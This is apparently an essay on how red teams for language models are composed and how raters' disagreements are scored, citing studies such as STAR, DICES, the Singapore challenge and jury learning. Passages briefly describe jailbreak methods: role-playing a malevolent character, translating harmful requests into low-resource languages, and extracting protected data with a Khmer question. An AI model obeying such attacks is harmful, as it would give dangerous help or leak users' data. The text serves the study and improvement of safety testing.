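The equation holds for any set of guesses. Each tester's error is the error of the average guess plus the difference between that tester's guess and the average. If we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the average add up to zero.

The squared error of the average guess can therefore never exceed the testers' average squared error. But more variety can still make the estimate worse. If the third tester had guessed 22 instead of 16, the variance would have risen to 34.67, but the average squared error would have risen to 50.67, and the squared error of the group's guess would have risen from 4 to 16. More variety improves the estimate only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the average squared error. Even in the original example, the group did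 no better than the testers who guessed 8 and 12, who were each wrong by 2.

Red-teaming is mostly a search for flaws, and only one tester needs to find each flaw. Suppose two testers each find 60% of a chatbot's flaws. If their finds are independent, so that knowing what one found doesn't help predict what the other found, the second tester finds 60% of the 40% that the first missed, and together they find 84%. If they find the same flaws, the second tester adds nothing and the total stays at 60%. Real pairs will often fall between these totals, because some flaws are easy for everybody to find and others are hard for everybody. A pair who deliberately divided the work could find more than 84%.

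A weaker tester can therefore be the better hire. If the first tester finds 60% of flaws, a second who independently finds only 20% raises the total to 68%, while one who finds the same flaws as the first leaves it at 60%. When a team averages estimates, by contrast, a poor guesser can pull the average away from the truth.

In the position paper *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose using red-teaming to discover failures and field testing, which observes people's regular use of a system, to learn how widespread those failures are. A varied red team might discover that the medicine chatbot gives bad advice to patients who write in broken English, but the company would need a sample of real conversations to learn how often it does so.

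### Can a varied team beat the best testers?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They simulated problem-solvers looking for the highest number on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 11, and checked the points those distances ahead. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its steps led to one. Hong and Page ranked the solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. In both teams, each member started where the previous one had got stuck. The random teams finished about two points higher on average. The best solvers used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

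Hong and Page also proved mathematically that, under certain conditions, a large enough team picked at random from a big enough pool will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the pool's best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that these conditions practically contain the conclusion. One condition is that at every point short of the best solution, some solver in the pool can find an improvement. A large enough random team will therefore include every solver it needs to reach the best solution. The theorem compares this team with the "best" team, which in a big enough pool consists of copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not of diversity.

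In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer replied to the second point, arguing that the variety of step sizes does explain why the random teams succeeded. But in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the problem. Hong and Page had given every point a random value, so a solver that did well on one circle had no special advantage on the next. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points more similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another, and teams of the best solvers did better.

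A company choosing red-teamers faces much the same question. The people who broke its last model are probably the right ones to hire if the new model fails in the same ways, but if it fails in unfamiliar ways, their record is a poorer guide and variety is worth more. However, the simulated solvers differed only in how they searched, so the result gives a company some reason to hire people who look for flaws in different ways, but no direct reason to expect that people who differ in race, sex or nationality will do so.

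### Who was in Anthropic's crowd

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 324 workers in the United States who attacked Anthropic's early models. Nearly all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Of the 115 who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

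Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not test whether a worker's background affected the type or success of their attacks. They found that some workers were much better at the task than others. Because workers on Mechanical Turk earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, some saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another.

The clearest sign that different people find different flaws came from Anthropic's staff. In informal tests, they got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an approach missing from the crowd's data. Nobody in the crowd had asked for harmful code either, although the models had learned some Python. The staff's familiarity with the models is a more likely explanation for what they found than any demographic difference. The models are long obsolete, and the exercise now matters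 mainly as an early record of who did this work.

Majumdar and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that most employee red-teamers have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law and ethics. They also note that most testing takes place only in English.

### The STAR experiment

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and Google, came closer to a controlled test. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers, all living in the United States, held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation, specifying which rule to try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both.

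These instructions strongly affected what the testers looked for. Weidinger and colleagues sorted about 4,000 STAR conversations by theme, along with similar samples from Anthropic's crowd and the event at DEF CON. One theme, mostly gender bias, accounted for 1,013 conversations in STAR, 140 in Anthropic's sample and 45 in DEF CON's. The testers at DEF CON, who had looser instructions, concentrated on passwords, personal data and questions about how models are trained. A company can therefore change what a team looks for without changing its members. But this part of the study compared the topics testers raised, not the flaws they found, and the exercises involved different models. None of the exercises fully covered the kinds of conversation that real users had flagged as bad.

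The chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although its results for race alone and gender alone showed no significant differences. The researchers found this because their systematic instructions assigned testers to combinations of race and gender. A looser exercise could easily have missed it.

The researchers gave half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to outsiders, to test whether the attackers' identity mattered. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%. When breaking any rule counted as success, members succeeded in 41% and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study gives no good evidence that members find more flaws than outsiders. It also doesn't show whether they find different flaws, because the researchers reported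 how often attackers succeeded but did not compare the flaws that members and outsiders found.

Matching made a clearer difference to the ratings. Raters who belonged to the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for other raters, but its tables give 38% or 39%. The tables are more plausible, since these raters flagged about 40% of cases under each of the two rules. For hate speech, members of the targeted group flagged 50% of cases and other raters about 40%. The difference for stereotypes was too small to rule out chance.

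Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other raters were more often satisfied when the chatbot added a disclaimer, but more often objected when it failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Some of these differences probably reflect knowledge, because a person has to recognise an allusion to object to it. Some may reflect a stricter standard, and the percentages are not enough to separate the two explanations. Weidinger and colleagues give priority to the targeted group's judgment partly because its members would suffer the harm, so their argument concerns whose judgment should count as well as whose is more accurate.

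### Local knowledge and language

In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, ran the exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and describes it in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

The experts changed the list of harms before anyone tested a model. Their discussions started from an American benchmark for social bias with nine categories, including race, religion and age. Indian participants named caste as their top concern, and participants from five of the nine countries ranked regional bias, such as the belief that people from Shanghai are cunning, among their top three. The benchmark has neither category. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to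 work against the young.

The experts then posed as ordinary users and submitted 2,209 answers they considered biased, of which trained annotators accepted 1,335. Friendly-sounding questions worked especially well. For instance, a model asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people might name one. About 9.5% of the accepted answers fell into a category for biases specific to one country, such as caste.

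This is good evidence that local experts think of different harms, and that models show at least some of them. It does not show how many of the 1,335 answers another team would have missed, because no team from elsewhere tested the same models under the same rules. A follow-up in December had 308 online participants, and annotators accepted 61% of their submissions, compared with 60% for the experts in Singapore. This similarity is little evidence about whether experts are better testers, because the two events differed in length and participating countries, and the percentages leave out attempts that testers did not think worth submitting.

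IMDA also reported that 69.4% of the accepted answers were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. These shares don't show how often attempts in each group succeeded. If the testers had made 69.4% of their attempts in regional languages, models that failed equally often in both groups could have produced the same figures. IMDA acknowledged that the testers' command of the languages had some influence. The annotators also differed, since people from each country judged the answers in its language and staff linked to IMDA judged the English ones.

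In a second challenge, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. IMDA's first account, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English, but only one simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This example involves only one person and one app, and IMDA also saw the same prompt fail on one attempt and extract data on another. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA's report on the challenge concluded more broadly that weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

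A team that works only in English will miss flaws if safeguards are weaker in other languages, but it does not always need native speakers to find them. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got harmful help from GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Translation software would be less useful for finding the biases that the experts described in Singapore. One involved the Chinese expression "hit the porcelain", which originally referred to elderly people who fake an injury to claim compensation. A tester who saw only a literal translation would not know that the phrase could carry a prejudice about old people.

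### When testers look for prejudice against themselves

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities to get an AI model to express prejudice against people like them. Many Koreans look down on universities outside Seoul, and employers may rate their graduates lower for the same work. The participants had 45 minutes each and together made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were unclear and 16 failed.

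Several participants based attacks on their own experience. A private tutor had heard that parents in his area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, so he had the model play a parent who interviews a tutor and then complains about him to a friend. A tester from elsewhere might not have thought of this detail. Some of the successes are harder to interpret. In 37 attempts, participants told the model to play a prejudiced person, so a model that said prejudiced things was doing what the user asked. STAR's raters had disagreed about a similar question, whether a stereotype in a fictional story breaks the rule.

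The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that these testers found more flaws, or different ones, than other testers would have. Its best measurements are of how the task affected the testers. Their distress rose sharply during the task (an effect size of 1.08, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large). They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet many described a sense of purpose in protecting others, and 14 said the session was too short.

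Anthropic's crowd workers, who could choose topics they felt comfortable with, generally enjoyed their work. Kim and colleagues' testers may have responded differently because they had to provoke insults against themselves, but the researchers could not isolate this cause because they had no other testers doing the same task. They also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a company that recruited without such screening might do more harm.

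### The case for expertise

For many dangerous failures, the most useful difference between testers is what they know. Some of Anthropic's crowd workers asked the model how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether these workers knew enough to judge the answers. A group of patients could vary in every demographic respect and still miss that the medicine chatbot had recommended a lethal drug combination. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

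Knowledge and social background overlap. The experts in Singapore knew about caste or regional prejudice partly because of where they had lived, and many had also studied such things professionally, so the exercise cannot separate these two sources of knowledge. *Organization Matters* (2025) cannot settle the matter either, because it is a qualitative study of 15 people involved in red-teaming. Such a study can describe how organisations use different testers but cannot count the flaws that each kind finds.

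Research on teams in general gives little reason to expect large gains from variety alone. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, combined results from more than 600 research reports. Demographic diversity and differences in job background and ways of thinking all had positive but tiny correlations with performance, below 0.1 on average. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The correlations were somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, which would include much red-teaming, and this fits Fazelpour and Fleisher's expectation. But few of these teams had a job like finding flaws in AI systems, where a discovery by one unusual member is useful even if nobody else could have made it.

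### The cost of friction

Mixed teams can take longer to understand one another, and some of their disagreements produce nothing useful. In the search example, suppose two dissimilar testers lose time explaining their work to each other, so that each finds less than 60% of the flaws. If their finds remain independent, each could drop to about 37% before the pair did worse than two identical testers who together find 60%. A varied team can therefore lose a good deal of time to friction and still search better than a uniform one, provided its members find different things. If their finds overlap heavily, even a small delay may outweigh the benefit of variety.

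People may also take friction as a sign that a team is working badly. In *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale had small groups of fraternity and sorority members discuss a murder mystery, with a newcomer joining partway through. Groups whose newcomer came from a different fraternity or sorority identified the murderer more often, but they were less confident and thought their discussion had gone less well. A manager who judged red teams by how smoothly they worked might break up the better one. However, the students were solving a short puzzle with a known answer, and a testing team that works together for months may get used to its differences or tire of them.

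Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest two ways to reduce this drawback. A company can choose who talks to whom, so that people meet opposing views where they matter most without having to discuss everything with everyone. It can also ask testers for their reasons as well as their ratings. STAR did both without holding a meeting. When two raters gave very different ratings, a third read the conversation and their written reasons before giving another rating. The third rater usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

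A company could also check whether variety is worth the effort in its own team by recording which testers found each flaw. If two testers list 60 flaws each and 36 appear on both lists, the company knows about 84 flaws and has good reason to keep both. If the lists are identical, it should look for someone who works differently, whatever that person's background.

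## How scoring keeps or discards disagreement

Even if a varied team finds a flaw, the rule for combining its members' judgments into a score determines whether the manager who decides on the release hears of it. Suppose a patient who has taken a double dose writes to a medicine chatbot in broken English, and it replies, "You should be fine, but don't sleep on it if you feel sick." Ten raters judge the reply. Seven grew up speaking English and consider it an adequate warning. The other three learned English as adults and call it harmful, because a patient like this might take "don't sleep on it" as advice about going to bed.

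### Four ways to score ten votes

| Rule | Result | Value judgment it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not harmful, 7 to 3 | All raters count equally, and a harm that most of them don't see doesn't count |
| Average | 30% harmful | All raters count equally, and the pass mark sets how much minority concern is acceptable |
| Group-by-group report | 3 of 3 against 0 of 7 | This division between raters is worth reporting, while others, such as age, are not |
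| Review if two of the three affected raters object | Sent for review | Missing a harm to this group is worse than an unnecessary review |

With a majority vote, the manager sees a pass. From an average of 30%, she can tell that some raters objected, but not whether they have anything in common. The average also depends on whom the company hired. If the team had five raters from each group, and each group voted as it did before, the average would be 50%.

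The review rule gives three people extra influence, and the company has to decide how many of them must object before a reply goes to review, which is another case of inductive risk. Suppose each of them wrongly objects to 10% of harmless replies, independently of the others. If one objection were enough, 27% of harmless replies would go to review, but if the rule required two, only about 3% would. Requiring two also means missing more real harms. If each rater notices a certain harm half the time, again independently, at least one of the three will object in 87.5% of cases, but at least two will in only 50%.

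Three raters are too few to establish what patients with little English generally think. If only half of such patients would call the reply harmful, all three raters would still do so one time in eight. The split along group lines is harder to attribute to chance. There are 120 ways to pick three people out of ten, so three objections made at random would come from exactly these three raters once in 120 times. But a team that checked 200 replies with three objections each should expect one or two such matches by chance. The raters might also agree for some other reason, such as having taken the same English course. The team could settle this by showing the reply to 50 people who are learning English and asking what they would do next.

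### A dataset with 104 raters per conversation

Most rating projects use three to five raters per item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used far more to study how people judge chatbot safety. They took 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For 990 of these, they collected 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States. They had 123 Americans rate all of the other 350, then removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104 raters, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

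Each of these raters answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A company that relied on the majority of this deliberately varied crowd would have passed about 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied the company's policy more strictly without being better judges of harm.

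*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The whole pool would have flagged the conversation by majority vote, but the White raters alone would not. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

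### Telling a pattern from noise

Some disagreements are mistakes. The simplest check is to ask the same raters again a few weeks later, because a rater who changes her mind without a reason probably had no firm view. Another is to ask raters to explain their labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained each label, and then judged whether the explanations were valid. If the person who gave a label later rejects their own explanation for it, the label is probably an error. If people accept explanations for two different labels on the same pair, the sentences can probably be read both ways.

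*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether disagreement follows group lines by dividing how much a group's members agree with one another by how much they agree with outsiders. A result above 1 suggests that the group has a view of its own. The researchers then shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculate. If few of the random groups score as high as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. This applies the one-in-120 argument to a whole dataset, and the researchers also report results corrected for the number of groups tested. The result can still depend on how they measure agreement. In the 350 DICES conversations, Latino raters agreed with one another most by one measure, and White raters did by two others.

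One strict rater who judges 350 conversations contributes 350 strict ratings, which could look like a difference between groups. Homan and colleagues dealt with this by using a *multilevel model*, which estimates each person's strictness separately. In simplified form, the rating that person *i* gives conversation *j* is

rating = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Here α is the overall level, αᵢ is how strict rater i is, and γⱼ is how unsafe raters in general find conversation j. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, its β is that group's difference from a reference group, and ε is whatever remains.

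Homan and colleagues fitted versions of this model to 101,286 ratings by 252 people. Neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference, but combinations of them did. White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men of the same group, while East Asian women reported fewer. A company that broke down its results by race and gender separately could miss this. The largest differences, however, were between the three rounds of data collection, which used different people and partly different conversations.

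A model that included only the individual rater and the conversation accounted for about 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding demographics and the collection round raised this to about 60%. Group differences could still be real, because a rater's individual strictness already includes any effect of belonging to a group. But if a team already knows how someone rates, her demographic profile adds very little information about her ratings.

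### Why a group predicts its members poorly

Raters of the same race differed considerably even on the lynching conversation, where the gap between Black and White raters was large. Guessing that every Black rater had called it unsafe and that no White rater had would be right for 32 of these 48 people. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right for 25.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, including the 350 DICES conversations. They trained a small language model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person had rated a text. If the model had seen other ratings by the same person, including that person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat. Including an ID number for the person improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID gave no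 substantial further improvement. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, demographics gave almost no improvement.

The small gain for familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. The model had apparently used their profiles to identify them individually. All the raters lived in the United States, and the study considered only four attributes, so others might predict more. An earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), by contrast, found that demographics helped more than IDs.

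So a company can't hire one person who learned English as an adult and assume her votes represent all such patients. It needs several, and should expect them to disagree.

### Soft labels

A team can also keep the share of votes each option received, called a *soft label*. For the chatbot's reply, it would be 0.3 harmful and 0.7 not harmful. A soft label contains more information than the average only when there are more than two options. In an example from LeWiDi, a contest for systems that learn from disagreement, four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average is 1.25, which would mean the questions are slightly similar, though none of the four rated them that way. The soft label gives each answer a weight of 0.25, so it preserves the split between the two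 low ratings and the two high ones.

Developers can then train an automatic grader to predict the spread and measure how far off its predictions are. For yes-or-no questions, the contest added up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a grader predicted 0.1 harmful and 0.9 not harmful for the chatbot's reply, its error would be |0.3 − 0.1| + |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.4. For rating scales, the contest used a measure that also includes the distance between ratings, so predicting 4 when people said 5 counts as a smaller error than predicting −5.

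Predicting each rater's label and then pooling the predictions seems to work well. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, did this with language models and got competitive soft labels. Orlikowski and colleagues found that giving models raters' ID numbers brought the predicted spread of labels closer to the real one, mostly for texts on which people disagreed a lot. Another team in the LeWiDi-2025 contest reported gains from using nationality and ethnicity. But two of the contest's four datasets had only four raters each, so a demographic profile could easily have identified an individual rater in those datasets.

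Like the average, however, a soft label does not record who disagreed.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning preserves this information. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed the technique in *Jury Learning* to judge whether online comments are toxic. They cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's accuracy score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once labels from people outside the majority counted properly. On that scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

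Jury learning uses a dataset that records who gave each label to train a model that predicts how each of these people would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, split equally among White, Hispanic, Asian American and Black jurors. The software draws people who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this many times and reports the median of the averages. The developer can also see which jurors dissented and the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

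The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The error figures can't show whether the new classifications were better, because that depends on whose judgment ought to count.

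The choice of jury is therefore a value judgment, though an explicit one. If the chatbot's developer gave half the seats to people who learned English as adults, and the jurors voted as in the example, the share calling the reply harmful would rise from 30% to 50%. The software also only predicts the jurors' votes, without showing the new reply to the actual people, so it could easily miss an objection unlike any they had raised before, such as one based on a misunderstood idiom.

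### When a model replaces the raters

Many teams score answers with language models, called *judge models*. A typical judge receives a question, the text to judge and a list of options, such as A for "not offensive at all" through E for "very offensive". It calculates the probability that each letter comes next. The team can take the most likely letter as the verdict or keep all five probabilities as a soft label. Other judges write out their reasons before giving a grade. Judges are fast and cheap enough to score every answer in a large test, which few companies could pay people to do.

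In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whose judgments language models reproduce when used as judges. They gave 23 openly available models 7,210 texts that people had already rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely each model's probabilities matched each group's ratings. All the models without instruction-tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests), and at least most of those with it, matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average difference in score between White and Black raters was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models and 0.089 for the others. Every model matched raters with a college education best, and gender made almost no difference.

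Telling instruction-tuned judges to answer as a member of the missing group moved their scores further from the actual ratings of several groups. When told to judge offensiveness as a Black person, they moved further from Black raters' scores by an average of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges exaggerated a real difference, since Black raters scored texts 0.052 above the overall average for offensiveness, but the instruction raised the judges' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the instruction to answer as a woman raised scores by 0.039.

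Larger models matched people better overall but did not respond better to these instructions. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the study does not show how the leading commercial models would do. The texts were all in English. Each had about six ratings, so the figures for any one group on any one text are very rough.

### Errors that models share

The models came from five different developers and still leaned the same way on race and education. This matters because companies often use a second model to check the first, as Anthropic did with GPT-5. A second judge, like a second red-teamer, helps only if it doesn't miss the same things. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful replies and their errors are independent, all three will miss just 0.8% of those replies. If their errors are identical, all three will miss the same 20%, and their agreement will give the company false confidence.

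Occhipinti and colleagues compared group averages, which don't show whether the judges misjudged the same texts. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared errors more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), across more than 350 models. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both studies give reason to expect that the more capable models released since then will share more errors.

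Automated red-teaming can have the same weakness. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write test questions for a chatbot while a classifier picked out offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of such replies, far more than a few people could have found by hand. But a team that reads only the flagged replies won't see the offensive ones the classifier misses, however many questions the first model writes. To find them, the team could have people, including some from the affected groups, rate a random sample of the unflagged replies.

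### One decision with a record of the disagreement

A company has to decide whether to release a chatbot even when raters disagree about it. Weidinger and colleagues point out that red-teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations, but they still kept every rating in their STAR experiment. A manager can likewise make one decision and attach the votes, the raters' reasons and her own reason for overruling anyone.

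For the reply about the double dose, the record might show that all three raters who learned English as adults objected to an idiom, and that the manager released the chatbot because she considered the risk small. If patients later complain, her colleagues will know which replies to check first and whether she rejected the objection or never received it. They could not learn either from a record containing only "passed, 7 to 3."

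Current reporting falls far short of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that links each published score to its benchmark, subset and scoring rule, and applied it to about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of those results, the report left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test. A company that doesn't publish such settings is unlikely to publish its raters' objections, though it could still keep the objections for its own reviewers.

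Detailed records can also expose the raters, since colleagues could work out who the three were. Homan and colleagues protected anonymity by grouping four Middle Eastern or North African raters with three others as "Other". This mixed group was 2.6 times more likely than White raters not to call a conversation safe, but readers can't tell which members held that view. A company could avoid this loss by publishing the raters' reasons without their profiles and giving the full record only to the people who review the decision.

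## When employees object

A manager can weigh her raters' objections only if they reach her. Some important objections concern matters that nobody asks a rater to judge, such as which tests to run and when to start them. An employee with such an objection usually takes it to a manager first. It may then have to get past a safety committee and an executive to reach the board, and any of these people can reject it, reduce it to a line in a report or decide that it is somebody else's responsibility.

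### From tester to board

Suppose a tester of the medicine chatbot notices that all 200 patient messages are in fluent English. If she objects, her manager can agree and have another set written, which takes a few days. He can also tell her there is no time, and then nobody above him will know she objected unless she put it in writing. She may also say nothing to him. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

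If the manager passes the objection on, it may still fall outside the committee's remit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group deals only with severe harm as the Preparedness Framework defines it, so it would have reason to discuss a complaint that the company's biological weapons tests were too easy, but not patients who write in broken English. The group also works from a report that other staff compile, and if they leave the complaint out, the group sees the test scores without learning that anyone doubted them. The chief executive can then overrule the group, and the board is unlikely to reverse his decision unless somebody tells it about the dispute.

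OpenAI and Anthropic have both given employees ways to raise concerns when a manager is unhelpful. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible breach of the framework or a problem with how it is applied. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promised in the policy not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

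These channels work better for reporting broken rules than for raising disagreements. A tester who learns that colleagues skipped a required test can point to the requirement. But if she thinks the required test is the wrong one, an investigator can truthfully reply that everyone followed the rules. In Longino's terms, she has a venue for criticism but no assurance of uptake.

By the time testing starts, the company may also have made promises that are hard to withdraw. In 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests on GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, according to three people quoted anonymously in the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before testing began. A tester who objected then would have been asking leaders to abandon a date they had already set.

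### Experiments on dissent

An objection can help a group even if it is wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues showed this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), an experiment with 135 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of four job candidates. The researchers divided the information among the members so that nobody could identify the best candidate from their own share alone, a set-up psychologists call a *hidden profile*.

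A team can unanimously choose the worse of two options when its members know different things. For example, three testers must choose between two versions of a medicine chatbot, and all the faults are equally serious. All three testers know about the same two faults in version A. Each also knows about one fault in version B, but a different one, so B has three faults in total. Each tester sees two faults in A and only one in B, so B wins the vote 3 to 0 even though A is better. The testers could discover the mistake by comparing notes, but people who already agree have little reason to do so.

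In the experiment, groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started with a disagreement did significantly better, even if no member had favoured the right candidate. They did better still if one member had. Whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other made no significant difference. Dissent helped mainly because these groups discussed the information more intensively, and to a lesser extent because their discussions were less biased. In the chatbot example, a tester who wrongly preferred some version C would at least make the other two explain their objections to both C and A.

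Telling someone to object, as Israeli military intelligence did with *Ipcha Mistabra*, may not bring the same benefit as sincere dissent. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that heard someone who sincerely held a minority view with groups that heard a devil's advocate, who was instructed to argue for that view. The advocate's real opinion was either unknown to the group, known to match the assigned view, or known to oppose it. Sincere dissenters stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate. In a related experiment, reported in *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up further support for what they already believed.

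Even assigned advocates who were known to believe their own case did worse than sincere dissenters, so listeners may discount an argument once they know somebody assigned it. An assigned critic can still be better than none. In a meta-analysis of experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. Red-teamers have an advantage over ordinary devil's advocates because they can show people what the model did. If it gave a lethal dose, that output is no less convincing because someone was assigned to look for it. But when red-teamers argue that the company is testing for the wrong thing, they have only their argument, and listeners may discount it too.

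Testing teams resemble the groups in Schulz-Hardt's experiment because a nurse, a pharmacist and a programmer each know something the others don't. But the participants in these experiments were students of equal rank who met for a short task and risked nothing by disagreeing. The hidden-profile task also had a correct answer, while a decision to release a chatbot depends partly on how much harm people are willing to accept. The experiments are good evidence that disagreement makes people share and examine more information, but a company cannot learn from them how large the benefit would be after months of working together, or whether a manager who heard the better argument would act on it.

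### Red teams told to let the defenders win

Managers can also decide in advance how much a red team may find. For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and may delay the release.

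A tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the "blue team", which defends the system, win to avoid a lot of trouble later. Another outsourced tester's team broke into weather prediction software, paused sensors linked to its AI and generated fake reports of weather disasters. The leadership at first thought the reports might be useful for promoting the product on social media, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. He said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

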